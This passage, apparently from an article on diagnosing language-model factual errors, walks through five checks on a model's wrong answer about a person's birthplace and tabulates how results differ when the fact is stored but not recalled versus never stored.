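The internal distinctions could be more precise, but a developer who uses a commercial model through its public interface can't measure them. Enrichment and extraction failures also don't have separate fixes yet, so knowing which step failed would not change what a developer does.

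### Five checks on one wrong answer

Suppose a model says that Edda Rosvall was born in Gothenburg, where she spent her career, when she was actually born in Kalmar. A developer could narrow down the cause with five checks, running each in a new session so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

The developer asks for her birthplace in ten different ways, such as her home town at birth or the city where she was born. The model answers "Gothenburg" all ten times, so the error is persistent. If the correct answer, "Kalmar", had appeared once or twice, the model might have stored the fact or made a lucky guess. A majority vote would still have chosen "Gothenburg", so the developer would have needed a way to pick out the rarer answer.

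The developer next supplies the local newspaper article that probably appeared in the training text, cut off just before it names Rosvall's birthplace. The model continues with "Kalmar". To check that the article doesn't give the answer away, the developer replaces Rosvall's name with an invented one, and the model continues with "Stockholm". The model therefore seems to have stored Rosvall's birthplace, which makes the error a recall failure.

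With reasoning switched on, the model answers "Kalmar" in six of eight attempts, so reasoning would be a reasonable fix for this question and perhaps for others like it. If reasoning had failed, the fact might still be stored in the model, but the developer would have no reliable way to retrieve it and would need an outside source.

**Permission to abstain.** The developer switches reasoning off again and tells the model it may say "I don't know" if it is unsure. The model still answers "Gothenburg". This makes it unlikely that pressure to answer is the main cause, and more likely that the model strongly associates Rosvall with Gothenburg. The model shows no sign of doubt, so training that rewards abstention might not prevent this error.

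**A supplied document.** Finally, the developer provides a short biography that gives Kalmar as Rosvall's birthplace, and the model answers correctly. Retrieval would work if the search system could find such a page. If the model had still answered "Gothenburg" with the biography, finding better documents would not have solved the problem. The developer should also try a page about Rosvall that leaves out her birthplace, to see whether the model abstains or answers "Gothenburg" again.

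The next table compares these results with what the developer would probably see if the model had never stored her birthplace.

| Check | Rosvall's birthplace stored but not recalled | Birthplace never stored |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases | Wrong every time | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses |
| Original context | Right | Wrong |
| Thinking | Mostly right | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses |
| Permission to abstain | Same wrong answer | Often "I don't know", if the model has learned to abstain |
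| Supplied document | Right | Right |

Each check comes from a different line of research, and no one seems to have tested whether the whole sequence predicts the best fix. The paraphrase and document checks give nearly the same results in both columns. A developer who ran only those two might conclude that the model lacked the fact and pay for retrieval or new training text, when switching on reasoning would usually have been enough.
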